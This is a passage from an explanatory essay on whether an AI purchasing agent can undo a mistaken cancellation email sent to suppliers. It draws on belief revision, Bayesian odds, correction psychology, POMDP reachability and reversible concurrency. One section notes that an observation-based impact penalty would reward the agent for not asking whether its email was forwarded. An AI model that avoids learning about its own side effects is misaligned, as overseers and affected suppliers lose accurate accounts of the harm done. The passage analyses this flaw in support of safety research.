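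Recovery guarantees that repeating the original message undoes a retraction. An email followed by its retraction runs in the opposite order, with B first adding a belief and then giving it up. For the retraction to undo the email, B's beliefs would have to satisfy (K + φ) ÷ φ = K, which AGM does not require and which only the bottom row satisfies.

Recovery is doubtful even for the sequence of events it covers. Suppose B believes that the finance department cancelled the order, and therefore that the order is cancelled. B then gives up the belief that it is cancelled at all. Later, B learns from a haulier that it is cancelled. Recovery implies that B would again believe the finance department cancelled it, although the haulier did not say who did.

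### The same two emails in odds

Beliefs also come in degrees, and the remaining difference is easy to calculate with Bayes' rule. The odds after a message equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the message is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose B gives odds of 19 to 1 that the order stands, a probability of 0.95. The cancellation email is 100 times more likely if the order has been cancelled than if it stands. After B reads it, the odds become 19 to 100, and the probability falls to 19/119, or about 0.16.

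A correction that is 100 times more likely if the order stands than if it doesn't would multiply the odds by 100 and return them to 19 to 1. In this sense, a message of equal weight in the other direction is an exact inverse. But B has just seen this sender contradict itself within twenty minutes. If B therefore gives the correction a weight of only 20 to 1, the odds become 380 to 100, a probability of 0.79 that the order stands. B saw a 1 in 20 chance of no order before the emails and now sees about a 1 in 5 chance, which might be enough to make a supplier ask for a deposit.

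A careful reasoner who distrusts the second email because the sender is unreliable would also give the first less weight. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the sender is careful and gets the order's status right 100 times in 101, and a 0.1 chance that the sender is careless and gets it right two times in three. Errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. For either kind of sender, "cancelled" followed by "stands" is equally likely whether the order stands or not, because one email is right and the other wrong either way. Together, the emails give B no evidence about the order's status, so B returns to 0.95.

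The retraction does not restore B's trust in the sender. The probability of sending one right and one wrong email is about 0.01 for a careful sender and about 0.22 for a careless one, so after seeing both emails, B lowers the probability that the sender is careful from 0.9 to 0.28. Before the two emails, a cancellation from this sender would have multiplied B's odds that the order was really cancelled by about 23. The next cancellation, on any order, will multiply those odds by only about 3.

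So the shortfall at 0.79 is not inevitable. It appears if B fails to go back and discount the first email, or if B thinks errors are more common in one direction, perhaps because people seldom cancel by accident but often change their minds when they find they still need the goods. The sender loses credibility in both versions, and that loss can do more harm than the shortfall if the firm orders from B every week.

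### How people respond to corrections

These models describe reasoners who draw every consequence and follow their own rules exactly. Psychologists have tested how people respond to corrections, and found that information can keep affecting people after it has been corrected, which they call the continued influence effect.

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that a closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, reporting that the closet had been empty. Some participants read the correction right after the false report, others read it several messages later, and a comparison group never read about paint or gas. Everyone then answered questions about the fire, including some that required inferences about its causes and course.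 Participants who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire.

B does the same in the top row of the contraction table, keeping "in trouble" after giving up "cancelled". In these experiments, an immediate correction left as many inferences from the false report as a delayed one. The obvious explanation, that people draw many inferences from a false report and later fail to find them all, does not predict this. Participants relied less on the paint and gas when the correction also mentioned evidence of arson, which gave them another explanation for the fire. This suggests that "the order stands; the earlier email was meant for a different order" would work better than "the order stands", because it gives B another reason why a cancellation arrived.

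On average, misinformation has only a small effect after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation (r = −0.05, p = 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). On this evidence, a correction that people read removes most of the misinformation's effect.

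Results varied around this average in ways that matter to the suppliers. Corrections worked less well when the false information had come from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when the correction came after a delay. The finding on delay fits poorly with Johnson and Seifert's results, but it draws on many more people. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. This is evidence against the simplest version of the odds story, in which a sender who admits a mistake loses the standing to correct it. A supplier also has more at stake than a volunteer reading about an imaginary fire, and could telephone the buyer, so the laboratory figure may be too high or too low for trade.

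### Logics that add forgetting

Even if no message reliably reverses another, a logician can define an operation that directly reverses a message's effect. Several logics do this, and we should first check whether their operations would restore B's earlier beliefs.

The oldest of the methods is variable forgetting, which Su and colleagues take from work by Lin and Reiter in 1994. Forgetting a fact p in a formula means writing the formula once with p set to true and once with p set to false, then joining the two with "or". This gives the strongest consequence of the formula that doesn't depend on p. After the first email, B's beliefs are "if cancelled, then in trouble" and "cancelled". These reduce to "in trouble" when "cancelled" is set to true, and to a contradiction, which adds nothing to the "or", when it is set to false. So B forgets the cancellation but still believes that the buyer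 is in trouble.

Making B forget both facts removes too much. B is left with nothing, not even the rule it held before anyone wrote to it. Neither operation restores the original belief that the buyer is in trouble if the order is cancelled. Su and colleagues, however, use variable forgetting to calculate what one agent can infer about another's knowledge, and do not offer it as a model of memory loss.

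Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2018) model a loss of knowledge in *Forgetting complex propositions*. They avoid plausibility rankings because these suit belief better than knowledge. There is no natural order among possibilities that a person knows to be false. To make an agent forget whether p is true, their operation keeps the worlds that the agent considers possible and adds two copies of them, one with p made false throughout and one with p made true, leaving everything else in the copies unchanged.

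If B's only remaining world is "cancelled, in trouble", the copies are "stands, in trouble" and "cancelled, in trouble". The buyer is in trouble in both, so B keeps the conclusion here too. The operation makes the smallest change to what the agent knows, which leaves inferences in place. Compound statements allow more than one smallest change. Someone can stop knowing "the order is cancelled and the buyer is in trouble" by losing knowledge of either half, and the logic covers every such way.

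Belardinelli and Zhang come closest to modelling a retraction. Their operation represents an announcement that something might be false. "Please ignore my last email" is much like this, since it withdraws a claim without asserting the opposite. They prove that plausibility rankings cannot represent the simplest such case, in which Alice hears that her door might be open and stops having a view on whether it is. Roughly, a message in models that use these rankings either overrides her old ranking or leaves it in place, and neither turns a strict preference into a tie.

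In their own logic, a hedged announcement that φ might be false has no effect on people who already thought it might be. For anyone who believed φ, it readmits every world in the model in which φ is false. If φ is a plain fact and the model contains such a world, the person stops believing φ and gains no new belief about plain facts, as intended. But Alice, who believed the door was closed, also gains a new belief about herself, namely that she no longer believes it is closed.

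The word "every" can also make B lose an unrelated belief. Suppose B believes that the buyer's warehouse is in Rotterdam, and the model contains a world where the order stands and the warehouse is somewhere else. Once B hears that the cancellation might be false, B considers that world possible along with the rest, and so no longer believes that the warehouse is in Rotterdam, even though B had learned nothing about the warehouse from the first email.

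Belardinelli and Zhang note that recovery fails in this logic as well. Suppose supplier B believes the order is cancelled and supplier A has no opinion. A public statement that the order might not be cancelled makes B drop this belief and doesn't affect A. A second public statement, that the order is cancelled after all, restores B's belief but also gives it to A.

In their example of a private message, while Clark is distracted, Bob quietly tells Alice that her door might be open. Clark still believes that the door is closed and that Alice thinks so too. If the correction goes to B alone, the person to whom B forwarded the cancellation is in Clark's position, still believing that the order is cancelled and that B thinks so too.

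### Access that someone can take back

One recent logic does contain an exact inverse. In *Epistemic Skills*, Liang and Wáng (2024) make knowledge depend on an agent's skills. Each pair of worlds has a list of skills that don't help tell them apart, and an agent can distinguish the two only if she has a skill that isn't on the list. In their example, an agent with three skills knows a fact. When she loses two of them, she can no longer rule out a world where the fact is false, so she forgets it. In the extended version, Liang and Wáng (2025) also count positions and privileges, such as access to a closed archive, as skills.

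Suppose the agent had given B access to the folder containing A's price instead of emailing the price. In this logic, granting access adds a skill and revoking it removes the same skill. If B did not have access before, revoking it returns both B's skills and B's knowledge to what they were. The inverse works because the model calculates what B knows only from B's present skills, without any record of what B has already read.

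That fits a program that looks up the price each time it needs it and saves nothing, but not an employee who opened the folder and read the number. For people, revoking access undoes the disclosure only if nobody looked in the meantime. Similarly, supplier A reads both emails together, and the correction fully undoes the cancellation for A only if A ignores the first email.

### Who could perform the operation

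Each of these logics defines forgetting or contraction as a change the logician makes to the model. In the world, someone would have to make the corresponding change to B. An administrator can revoke access, and a program's owner can delete its records, but if B is a person, the purchasing agent can only send another message.

Belardinelli and Zhang's operation starts from a message, which makes it more realistic than forgetting that just happens. But under their definition, everyone who believed the statement responds to the hedge in the same way, even those who distrust the sender or suspect a ploy. In the odds example, this means assuming that the correction has whatever weight it needs.

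B could also cooperate by handling the order as if the cancellation had never arrived, even while its staff remember the email and have their own opinion of the buyer's finances. This would undo the part that the purchasing firm cares about most, provided B had not already acted on the first email, as C had. But that is B's decision, and none of the agent's actions can guarantee it.

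## Hidden beliefs and partly observed worlds

The logics of announcement and retraction describe how a message changes its recipients' beliefs. An agent also changes people's beliefs through actions they see only partly or not at all, and it usually cannot look up what they concluded.

### Changing a belief without a message

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic effect as a change that a sequence of actions causes in someone's knowledge or beliefs. It is a side effect if the agent's objective did not specify it. The three kinds described are false belief, ignorance and harmful true belief.

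An agent can create a false belief by telling someone something untrue, by doing something that others see and misread, or by changing the world unnoticed so that an accurate belief goes out of date. For example, if you eat the cake in the fridge while nobody is looking, the rest of the household still expects dessert. An agent can also leave people ignorant, as when a robot moves things to places nobody knows about or someone changes a shared password. True beliefs can also do harm. Suppose Bob thinks the mall is closed, and his virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open. He goes and catches an illness that is spreading there.

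Many of these cases involve no message. Suppose the purchasing agent doesn't email supplier B, but gives up the unloading slot for B's delivery because it plans to book a better one. B sees the slot disappear from a shared calendar and concludes that the order has been cancelled. The agent can rebook the slot in seconds, so the action would count as fully reversible if the state included only calendar entries.

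Klassen and colleagues count a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so people can lose knowledge without changing their minds. When the cake disappeared, everyone's belief about it stayed the same but became false. Putting an identical cake in the fridge before anyone looks would make the belief true again. The gridworld notion of undoing works well here, because restoring the object also restores the knowledge.

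### A robot, a human and two cupboards

Klassen and colleagues tested a way to avoid such effects in a simulated kitchen with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards. The robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a human comes in to do their own task. The robot sees everything, but the human can't see into closed cupboards and did not watch the robot. Each of them loses 1 point for every action they take.

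In experiments A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both, and can put them away in either cupboard. The human expects to find everything in its original place. In A and B, if the human doesn't find what they want in one cupboard, they try the other. In C, the human checks only one, and the robot doesn't know this.

Experiment D adds a wet floor that the human can't see and an upright "Wet Floor" sign to warn them. If the robot drives over the sign and knocks it down, the human slips and loses 10 points. In Experiment E, the right-hand cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the human sees the food but not that it has expired, and eats it, losing 3 points for time and 5 for illness.

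Klassen and colleagues compared three robots. The first considered only its own reward. The second also considered how well the human would do, but assumed that the human could see everything. The third used the proposed method, which accounts for what the human can see. The table shows the extra points that the human lost or gained after each robot had been in the kitchen.

| Experiment | The human's situation | Own reward only | Assumes the human sees everything | Proposed method |
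|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wants the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | wants the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | wants the dishes, checks one cupboard | −∞ (cannot finish) | 0 | 0 |
| D | wet floor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E | expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The robot with only its own reward put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The robot that assumed people could see everything put it all in the right-hand cupboard, which takes fewer steps to reach if you already know where things are. It also knocked over the sign, since a person who can see the water doesn't need one. It presumably left the cupboard open for a similar reason, because someone who saw everything would know that the food had expired.

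With the proposed method, the robot put everything back where it came from, went round the sign and closed the cupboard. It lost 4 points for returning the items and 2 for the detour.

Leaving the dishes in the wrong cupboard is reversible in the gridworld sense. The robot could still move them back because it knew where they were, so relative reachability with γ = 1 would add no penalty. But in C the misplaced dishes made the human's task impossible, because the human did not know where they were and the robot had already left.

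### Why the value depends on what the human has seen

The proposed method changes the robot's reward. At every step except the last, the robot receives α₁ · r, its ordinary reward r times a weight. At the last step it receives

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the state in which the robot leaves the kitchen, and h is the history of what the human has observed up to then. V(h, s) is the total reward the human can expect from that point on. The robot doesn't know what the human wants, so E averages over the value functions it considers possible. The weight α₂ sets how much the human's expected reward counts.

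An earlier version of the method, for humans who see everything, used V(s), a value that depends only on the state. That works if people choose their actions based on the state. People with a partial view choose based on what they have seen, so two people in the same state can act differently. Suppose the floor is wet and the sign has fallen. Someone who read the sign while it was standing walks around the water, but someone who has just come in slips. The same state can therefore have two values, so V(s) is not well defined. Klassen and colleagues use Baisero and Amato's solution, in which the history determines what the person does and the state determines how the environment responds.

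The same is true of supplier B, whose next step depends on its goods, its orders and whether it remembers a cancellation.

The robot's good behavior depends on weights that someone has to choose. Klassen and colleagues set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 4.01. In the first three experiments, the robot assumed the human was equally likely to want dishes or utensils. If it left everything in the corner, the human would lose 7 points in one case and none in the other, or 3.5 on average. If it put things back, the robot would lose 4. With equal weights, it would therefore have left everything in the corner. With α₁ at 1, α₂ has to be above about 1.14 for the robot to put things back.

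The formula also rewards the robot for improving the human's prospects, which could lead it to rearrange the kitchen without being asked. To prevent this, Klassen and colleagues suggest capping the last term at the expected value of the starting state.

### Limits of the kitchen method

Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand and computed the values from them. In other settings, someone would have to infer those policies from observation. An earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), proposes that the robot simulate the human. It would sample possible human rewards, find a good policy for each by reinforcement learning, and estimate the resulting values. This assumes that the robot has access to the human's observation function, which gives what the human would see in any situation, and that the human can do the same things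 as the robot.

The second limit they name is that the reward doesn't represent beliefs explicitly, so it can't penalize a false belief directly. The robot avoids creating one only if the belief would reduce the human's expected reward. Suppose that after the correction, supplier B still believes the buyer is in financial trouble and therefore asks for a deposit. The deposit costs the buyer money and may benefit B. A penalty based on B's reward would be 0, even though the agent caused B's false belief.

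The experiments also omit the case of a supplier reading its email. The human never observes the robot at work, so h is empty when the robot leaves. The general formula allows for people who see an act and misread it, or who receive a message, but none of the five experiments includes such a person. According to the workshop version, the scenarios were designed to illustrate properties of the method. They show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it would.

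*Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, a later paper by Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, addresses the missing penalty for false belief. It gives a planning program a goal and preferences about what others believe, such as that a certain person correctly believes a certain fact. In one test, eight agents moved about and shared secrets. Without preferences, the program reached its goal in 7 actions. With a preference for every true belief, its plan took 32 actions and satisfied 60 preferences out of a possible 64.

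This is a direct way to value true beliefs, but the preferences refer to what the planner believes others believe. If the planner wrongly thinks B has read the correction, it counts the preference as satisfied.

### The agent's estimate of what it cannot see

Klassen and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the kitchen robot could see the complete state, but agents dealing with people can't. In a 2023 talk, also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith argued that this may make epistemic side effects more dangerous than physical ones. People can see a broken vase and respond to it, but they can't inspect someone else's beliefs.

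Most measures of side effects assume the agent can see the damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects as fully observable, partially observable or unobserved, and lists relative reachability among the methods for observable ones. It also distinguishes observing an effect from recognizing it as harmful, since a robot may see the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds.

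The standard model of an agent with a limited view is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Like the gridworld, it has states, actions and transition probabilities, but the agent never sees the state. After each action the agent gets an observation that may fit several states, so it keeps a probability for every state. Researchers call this set of probabilities the agent's belief, but "estimate" avoids confusion with what the suppliers believe.

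Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, give the usual rule for updating it. If b is the old estimate, and the agent takes action a and observes o, the new probability of state q is

b′(q) = Σ b(q′) · T(o, q | q′, a) / P(o)

The sum runs over every state q′ the world may have been in. T(o, q | q′, a) is the probability that action a in state q′ leads to state q and produces observation o. P(o) is the overall probability of that observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

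Suppose that just before sending the correction, the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 that B hasn't opened the cancellation, 0.3 that B has read it without forwarding it, and 0.2 that B has read and forwarded it. Then a read receipt arrives, which rules out the first case and is equally likely in the other two, so their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. The probability that B forwarded the email has doubled, although B did nothing new.

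B then replies to the correction, "Noted, we'll ship on Friday." If B is equally likely to write this whether or not it forwarded the first email, the probabilities remain 0.6 and 0.4, no matter how many such replies B sends.

### Getting back, and knowing it

Unlike an agent in a fully observed gridworld, an agent with a partial view can return to an earlier state without finding out. Reachability in a POMDP is the highest probability of ever reaching the target under any policy that uses only the agent's past actions and observations. This probability includes cases where the agent reaches the target without recognizing it.

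*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter goal, belief-reachability. The agent must reach a target state and, at that moment, assign that state a probability of 1. For reversibility, this means the agent must be able to return to an earlier state and know that it has returned.

The two can differ greatly for supplier B. Let the target be that everyone who received the cancellation has learned that the order stands. The agent asks B to pass the correction on to anyone who got the first email. Suppose B has read the correction and, if there is anyone to tell, passes it on with probability 0.9. The probability of reaching the target is then 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.96. But if B never reports back, the agent can't be certain that it has reached the target, so the belief-reachability is 0.

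Asadi and colleagues show that the gap closes if the agent gets one extra action, which ends the process and reveals whether the agent was in the target state. In an office, the nearest equivalent is to ask B who else saw the cancellation and whether they have heard the news. B's answer has the same effect only if it is truthful and complete, and B may not know that its contact forwarded the email.

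### What an algorithm can decide

If the agent sees the whole state, an algorithm can calculate the highest probability of reaching a goal in time polynomial in the size of the model. Under partial observability, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that whether the agent can reach the goal with at least a given probability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every model. *A Note on Quantum Markov Models* (2019) states the theorem in terms of fixed sequences of actions, where the question is whether some sequence reaches a given goal state with probability at least τ.

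According to Fijalkow and colleagues, no algorithm can always approximate the best probability either, even to within one third.

Part of the difficulty is that there may be no best moment to stop waiting. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) with an agent that sees nothing and can either wait or commit. The world starts in a state where committing fails permanently, and each wait may move it to a state where committing succeeds.

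Suppose supplier B's ordering system discards any correction that arrives before the system has processed the cancellation, and that it has an even chance of processing the cancellation in any minute. If the agent waits n minutes and then sends the correction, it succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This probability is about 0.999 after ten minutes, but it never reaches 1, however long the agent waits. An agent that could see into B's system would wait until the cancellation had gone through and then send the correction.

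The difficulty therefore depends on how much certainty the question demands.

| Question about reaching the goal | If the agent sees only part of the state |
|---|---|
| Is there any chance at all? | Easy |
| Can the agent succeed with probability 1? | Decidable, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model |
| Can it get as close to 1 as anyone likes? | Undecidable |
| Can it succeed with probability at least τ, for example 0.9? | Undecidable |
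| Can it do so before a fixed deadline? | Decidable, but hard in the worst case |

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, show why the first question is easy. It reduces to looking for a path to the goal in a graph with an arrow from each state to every state that some action might lead to. If there is a path, an agent that picks its actions at random has some chance of following it. Otherwise, no policy can succeed. The three researchers also completed the proof that the second question is EXPTIME-complete, and showed that a successful policy may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

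### What this means in practice

The undecidability theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every model when there is no deadline. An agent may still be able to work out its chances of undoing a particular email, and most real tasks do have a deadline. Considering only policies with a small, fixed memory also makes the problem easier. The 2024 paper by Asadi and colleagues shows that deciding whether such policies can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete, which is hard in the worst case but decidable.

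Discounting also makes it possible to approximate reachability when the agent has only a partial view. The measure of Krakovna and colleagues, max E[γᴺ], gives little weight to late arrivals when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, arrivals after step 458 can add less than 0.01 to the total, so an algorithm can look 458 steps ahead and ignore the rest. The number of possible histories still makes this impractical for large models. When γ is exactly 1, no algorithm can approximate the measure for every model.

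The questions that remain decidable without a deadline are not very informative for email. The answer to the first is nearly always yes, because a correction almost always has some chance of reaching everyone, and the answer to the second is nearly always no, because there is almost always some chance that someone never reads it. A firm deciding whether to let an agent send cancellations would want an answer to the threshold question, such as whether the chance of a correction reaching everyone is 0.6 or 0.99.

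Algorithms can approximate the answer for some classes of POMDP. Fijalkow and colleagues prove this for POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that learns the state once can track it from then on. Supplier B's case doesn't fit this class, because the agent sees the same empty inbox whether or not B forwards the email. *Revealing POMDPs* studies a class in which every state the world enters has some chance of being revealed to the agent. Supplier B's case doesn't fit this class either, because no supplier sends even occasional complete reports of what its staff and their contacts believe.

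Fijalkow and colleagues mention two programs, PRISM and Storm, that calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal. They note that the bounds need not converge on the true value. Bounds of 0.90 and 0.97 might still be enough for a decision. An algorithm can always approximate the highest probability of avoiding a set of bad states forever. So, in principle, it is easier to calculate how well an agent can avoid a bad state than how well it can return to a good one.

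All these results assume the agent has a correct model of the world, including its probabilities. But nobody has measured how often supplier B forwards a cancellation within twenty minutes. For an agent in an office, the missing probabilities are probably a bigger obstacle than the undecidability theorem.

### The forwarded email that counts as no change

An agent could avoid the need for such a model by measuring its impact only on what it can observe. The purchasing agent sees its own inbox, its sent messages and the order status in its firm's system. Let o(s) be what it sees when the world is in state s. If B reads the cancellation without forwarding it, the world is in one state, s₁. If B also forwards it, the world is in another, s₂. The agent sees the same thing in both, so o(s₁) = o(s₂). Any penalty d calculated from observations must then be equal too:

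d(o(s₂); b) − d(o(s₁); b) = 0

Here b is the baseline, expressed in the same observations. The forwarding counts as no change. This holds for any choice of d, including unreachability and relative reachability, because the information is already missing from the input.

Such a measure also discourages the agent from finding out whether B forwarded the email. If the agent asks and B says yes, the inbox contains a message that would not be there if the agent had done nothing. With the stepwise inaction baseline and an inbox that the agent can't empty, the measure penalizes the question but not the forwarding.

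Averaging the penalty over the agent's estimate is better. If the penalty would be d₁ without the forwarding and d₂ with it, the agent in the example would receive a penalty of 0.6 · d₁ + 0.4 · d₂ before asking anything. A truthful answer would change this to d₁ with probability 0.6 or d₂ with probability 0.4, which has the same average. The agent would therefore no longer gain by staying ignorant, apart from any effect of the question itself.

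But this works only if the agent's model includes forwarding as a possibility. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent's state often includes only the features relevant to its task, and a purchasing task doesn't obviously require a record of whom B writes to. An agent without that feature in effect gives forwarding a probability of 0, which the update rule can never raise.

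## When third parties act on what the agent did

Suppose supplier C reads the correction at once, believes it, draws no conclusions about the buyer's finances and trusts the sender as much as before. C's beliefs about the order are back where they were, but C still can't deliver, because the goods now belong to another buyer.

C is a third party, someone other than the agent and its user who acts on what the agent did. The buyer, D, is also a third party, though indirectly, and never saw either email. D correctly believes that it bought goods from C, so D has no false belief for a message to correct. C's change of mind doesn't weaken D's claim either, because a sale normally stands even if the seller made it for a mistaken reason.

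So if the state recorded only what each supplier now believes about the order, which looked promising for B, C would appear fully restored.

### Prices and trades after a false news report

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 140 points, roughly 1 percent, in about three minutes. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and the index was close to its earlier level by about 1:13.

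Prices recovered because they follow what traders believe, and traders stopped believing the report. The recovery did not reverse trades completed at 1:10. Suppose someone sold 1,000 shares at $99, down from $100 a few minutes earlier. Once the price is back at $100, buying them back costs $1,000 more than the sale brought in. Unless an exchange cancels the trade, the seller needs the buyer's consent to undo it, and the buyer would lose $1,000 by agreeing.

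An index chart for that afternoon shows a dip and a recovery. It does not show who ended up with the shares.

### The order in which to undo things

Computer scientists have worked out what undoing an action requires once others have reacted to it in concurrent systems, where many programs run at once and exchange messages. Under causal-consistent reversibility, which Danos and Krivine introduced in 2004, a system may undo any action, but only after undoing every action that depended on it. Bernadet and Lanese (2016), in *A Modular Formalization of Reversibility for Concurrent Models and Languages*, call this the reference notion for such systems.

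In a single program, an undo button takes back the last action first. Several programs running at once may have no single last action. *Bridging Causal Reversibility and Time Reversibility* (Bernardo and Mezzina, 2022) explains that timestamps would identify one only if all the clocks agreed, which is hard to arrange. Causal reversibility instead treats an action as "last" if it has not yet caused any other.

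Bernadet and Lanese build such a system in four steps.

1. Give every action a label u with enough detail to work in both directions. The state before the action and the label must determine the state after it, and the state after it and the label must determine the state before.
2. Keep a history, the list of labels so far, next to the present state. A forward step adds a label to the end of the list. A backward step removes the last label and restores the state before that action.
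3. Specify which actions are independent, written u ⊥ v. If two independent actions happened one after the other, they could have happened in the opposite order with the same result.
4. Count two histories as the same if they differ only by swaps of neighbouring independent actions. The system can then undo any action that such swaps can bring to the end of the list.

In the history "C reads the cancellation, C sells the goods, B forwards the cancellation", B's forwarding is independent of what C does, so it can swap places with the sale. The sale then comes last, and C can undo it without waiting for B. But C's reading of the cancellation can't swap places with the sale, because C sold the goods in response to it, so the reading can't be undone as long as the sale stands.

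By the Loop Lemma, every forward step has a backward step that cancels it, and vice versa. Under causal consistency, two runs from the same starting point end at the same point exactly when they differ only by swaps of independent actions and by steps that the system took and then undid. Going backward therefore leads only to states that the system could have reached going forward.

Programmers use the rule to find bugs. *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (Oguchi, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one process keeps sending 0, another keeps sending 1, and a third divides by whatever it receives. When a 0 causes an error, the programmer wants to undo only the steps that delivered it. But all the numbers wait in one queue, so each message seems to depend on those ahead of it. Oguchi and colleagues give every message its own key,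 so that unrelated messages can change places and the programmer can undo the delivery of the 0 without also undoing the 1s.

Supplier B's ordering system could use something similar. Unlike restoring a backup, a causal rollback would remove only the cancellation and whatever followed from it.

### Whose consent each step needs

We can apply the rule to the three suppliers once we draw the dependences as arrows, each pointing from an action to one that depended on it. Suppose D has already promised the goods to a customer of its own, and nobody has read the correction yet.

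```
The agent sends the cancellation
 ├─> it reaches A's mailbox, unopened
 ├─> B reads it ──> B forwards it ──> B's contact reads it
 ├─> C reads it ──> C sells the goods to D ──> D promises them to a customer
 └─> the agent sends the correction
```

To get back to the start, everyone has to work from the right-hand ends towards the top.

| Backward step | What has to come first | Whose consent it needs |
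|---|---|---|
| D withdraws its promise | nothing | D and D's customer |
| C and D reverse the sale | D withdraws its promise | C and D |
| C forgets the cancellation | C and D reverse the sale | C |
| B's contact forgets the forwarded email | nothing | the contact |
| B takes back the forwarded copy | the contact forgets it | B and the contact |
| B forgets the cancellation | B takes back the copy | B |
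| The agent takes back the correction | nothing, while nobody has read it | whoever runs the suppliers' mail servers |
| The agent takes back the cancellation | all the steps above | whoever runs the suppliers' mail servers |

The correction is one more forward action in the graph. Under the rule, the agent would have to take back the correction before it could take back the cancellation. Sending a correction therefore differs from undoing, even when correcting is the best option.

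Supplier A's branch is the easy one to reverse because nobody has acted on A's copy. Removing both emails from the mailbox would be enough, and A would never have to know about them.

Three of the steps require people to forget something, which they can't do on request. A purchasing firm would be content to skip those if the goods were available again. It would still need the steps in the first two rows, which require consent from C, D and D's customer. The agent wrote to only one of the three and may not know that the other two exist.

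The agent might hope to correct C's belief about the order without undoing the sale to D. This amounts to undoing out of causal order, and *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* (2021) points out that it can produce states that no forward sequence of actions could reach. Here, C would believe that it owed the purchasing firm goods it had already sold to D. Ordinary trading would never lead to that state if C only sells goods that it believes are free.

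Such states can still be useful. The same work notes that long-running business transactions rely on out-of-order undoing, and a supplier that knows it is short of goods can look for more. Looking for more would be compensation, a new action that makes up for the earlier one without restoring the earlier state. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also counts a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification as compensation.

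### What the theorems take for granted

The Loop Lemma holds by definition, because Bernadet and Lanese write a backward rule for every forward rule. Likewise, *Enabling Replications and Contexts in Reversible Concurrent Calculus* (2021) lists four axioms that a system must satisfy for causal consistency to follow. The first is that "any reduction can be undone", where a reduction is one step of the computation. The theory therefore gives the right order for backward steps that exist, but it gives no reason to think that C has a backward step.

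It also assumes that everyone keeps a record. In the language that Danos and Krivine used, each process carries a memory and adds every action to the top of it. The record has to include the options that the process did not take. Bernardo and Mezzina illustrate this with a process that can do either a or b. In the ordinary notation, once the process has done a, its description no longer contains the option of doing b or a way back. A reversible version keeps b as an inactive part, which becomes available again if the process undoes a.

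Supplier C had two such options, to hold the goods for the firm or to sell them. C probably kept good records of the sale, with the date, the price and D's address, but they don't preserve the option of holding the goods, because C no longer has them. A complete record is enough to rebuild a program's past state, because that state consists of information, but even a perfect record of the sale only helps C find D and ask for the goods back.

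The theory also has no step for asking others to undo their actions. *A Theory of Reversibility for Erlang* (Lanese, Nishida and colleagues, 2018) adds a rollback command to part of Erlang, a language in which programs consist of processes that interact only through messages. A process can return to a checkpoint set by the programmer, and the rollback spreads to any other process that depended on the actions since that checkpoint. If one process started another, the second must undo everything it has done before the first can undo starting it. No process can refuse, whereas the same rollback between firms would require asking each firm to undo its part.

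Later versions of the theory do allow for steps that cannot be undone. *Transactions in RCCS* (Danos and Krivine, 2005) distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions. Under the rule about order, an irreversible action makes every step it depended on permanent, even if those steps were reversible when they happened. If nobody can reverse the sale to D, then nobody can undo C's reading of the cancellation or the agent's sending of it.

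*Retractable Contracts* (Barbanera, Dezani-Ciancaglini and colleagues, 2016) probably offers the closest formal model to a trade between firms. In its example, a buyer wants a bag or a belt and will decide whether to pay by card or in cash once she knows the price. The seller accepts cards for bags but not for belts. If she picks the belt and chooses to pay by card, the deal is stuck. Both sides then roll back together to the point where she chose the item, and she takes the bag instead. Other choices, such as how she pays, are unretractable.

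Unlike the purchasing firm and C, both parties here have a rollback rule before they start. In earlier work, Barbanera and colleagues let either side decide on its own to roll back, and found that this made it harder for a buyer and a seller to be compatible. They also consider it unfair for a seller to roll back without the buyer knowing.

Even a rule like this would not return the goods from D, because it triggers a rollback only when neither side can go forward and the buyer is still unsatisfied. The deal between C and D went through, and D has what it paid for. The purchasing firm is unsatisfied, but it was not part of that deal.

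### Who gains from refusing

The reachability formula treats other people's behaviour as random. That may be tolerable when they have no stake in whether the agent can return to its earlier state, but C and D do, since each made a deal it presumably liked.

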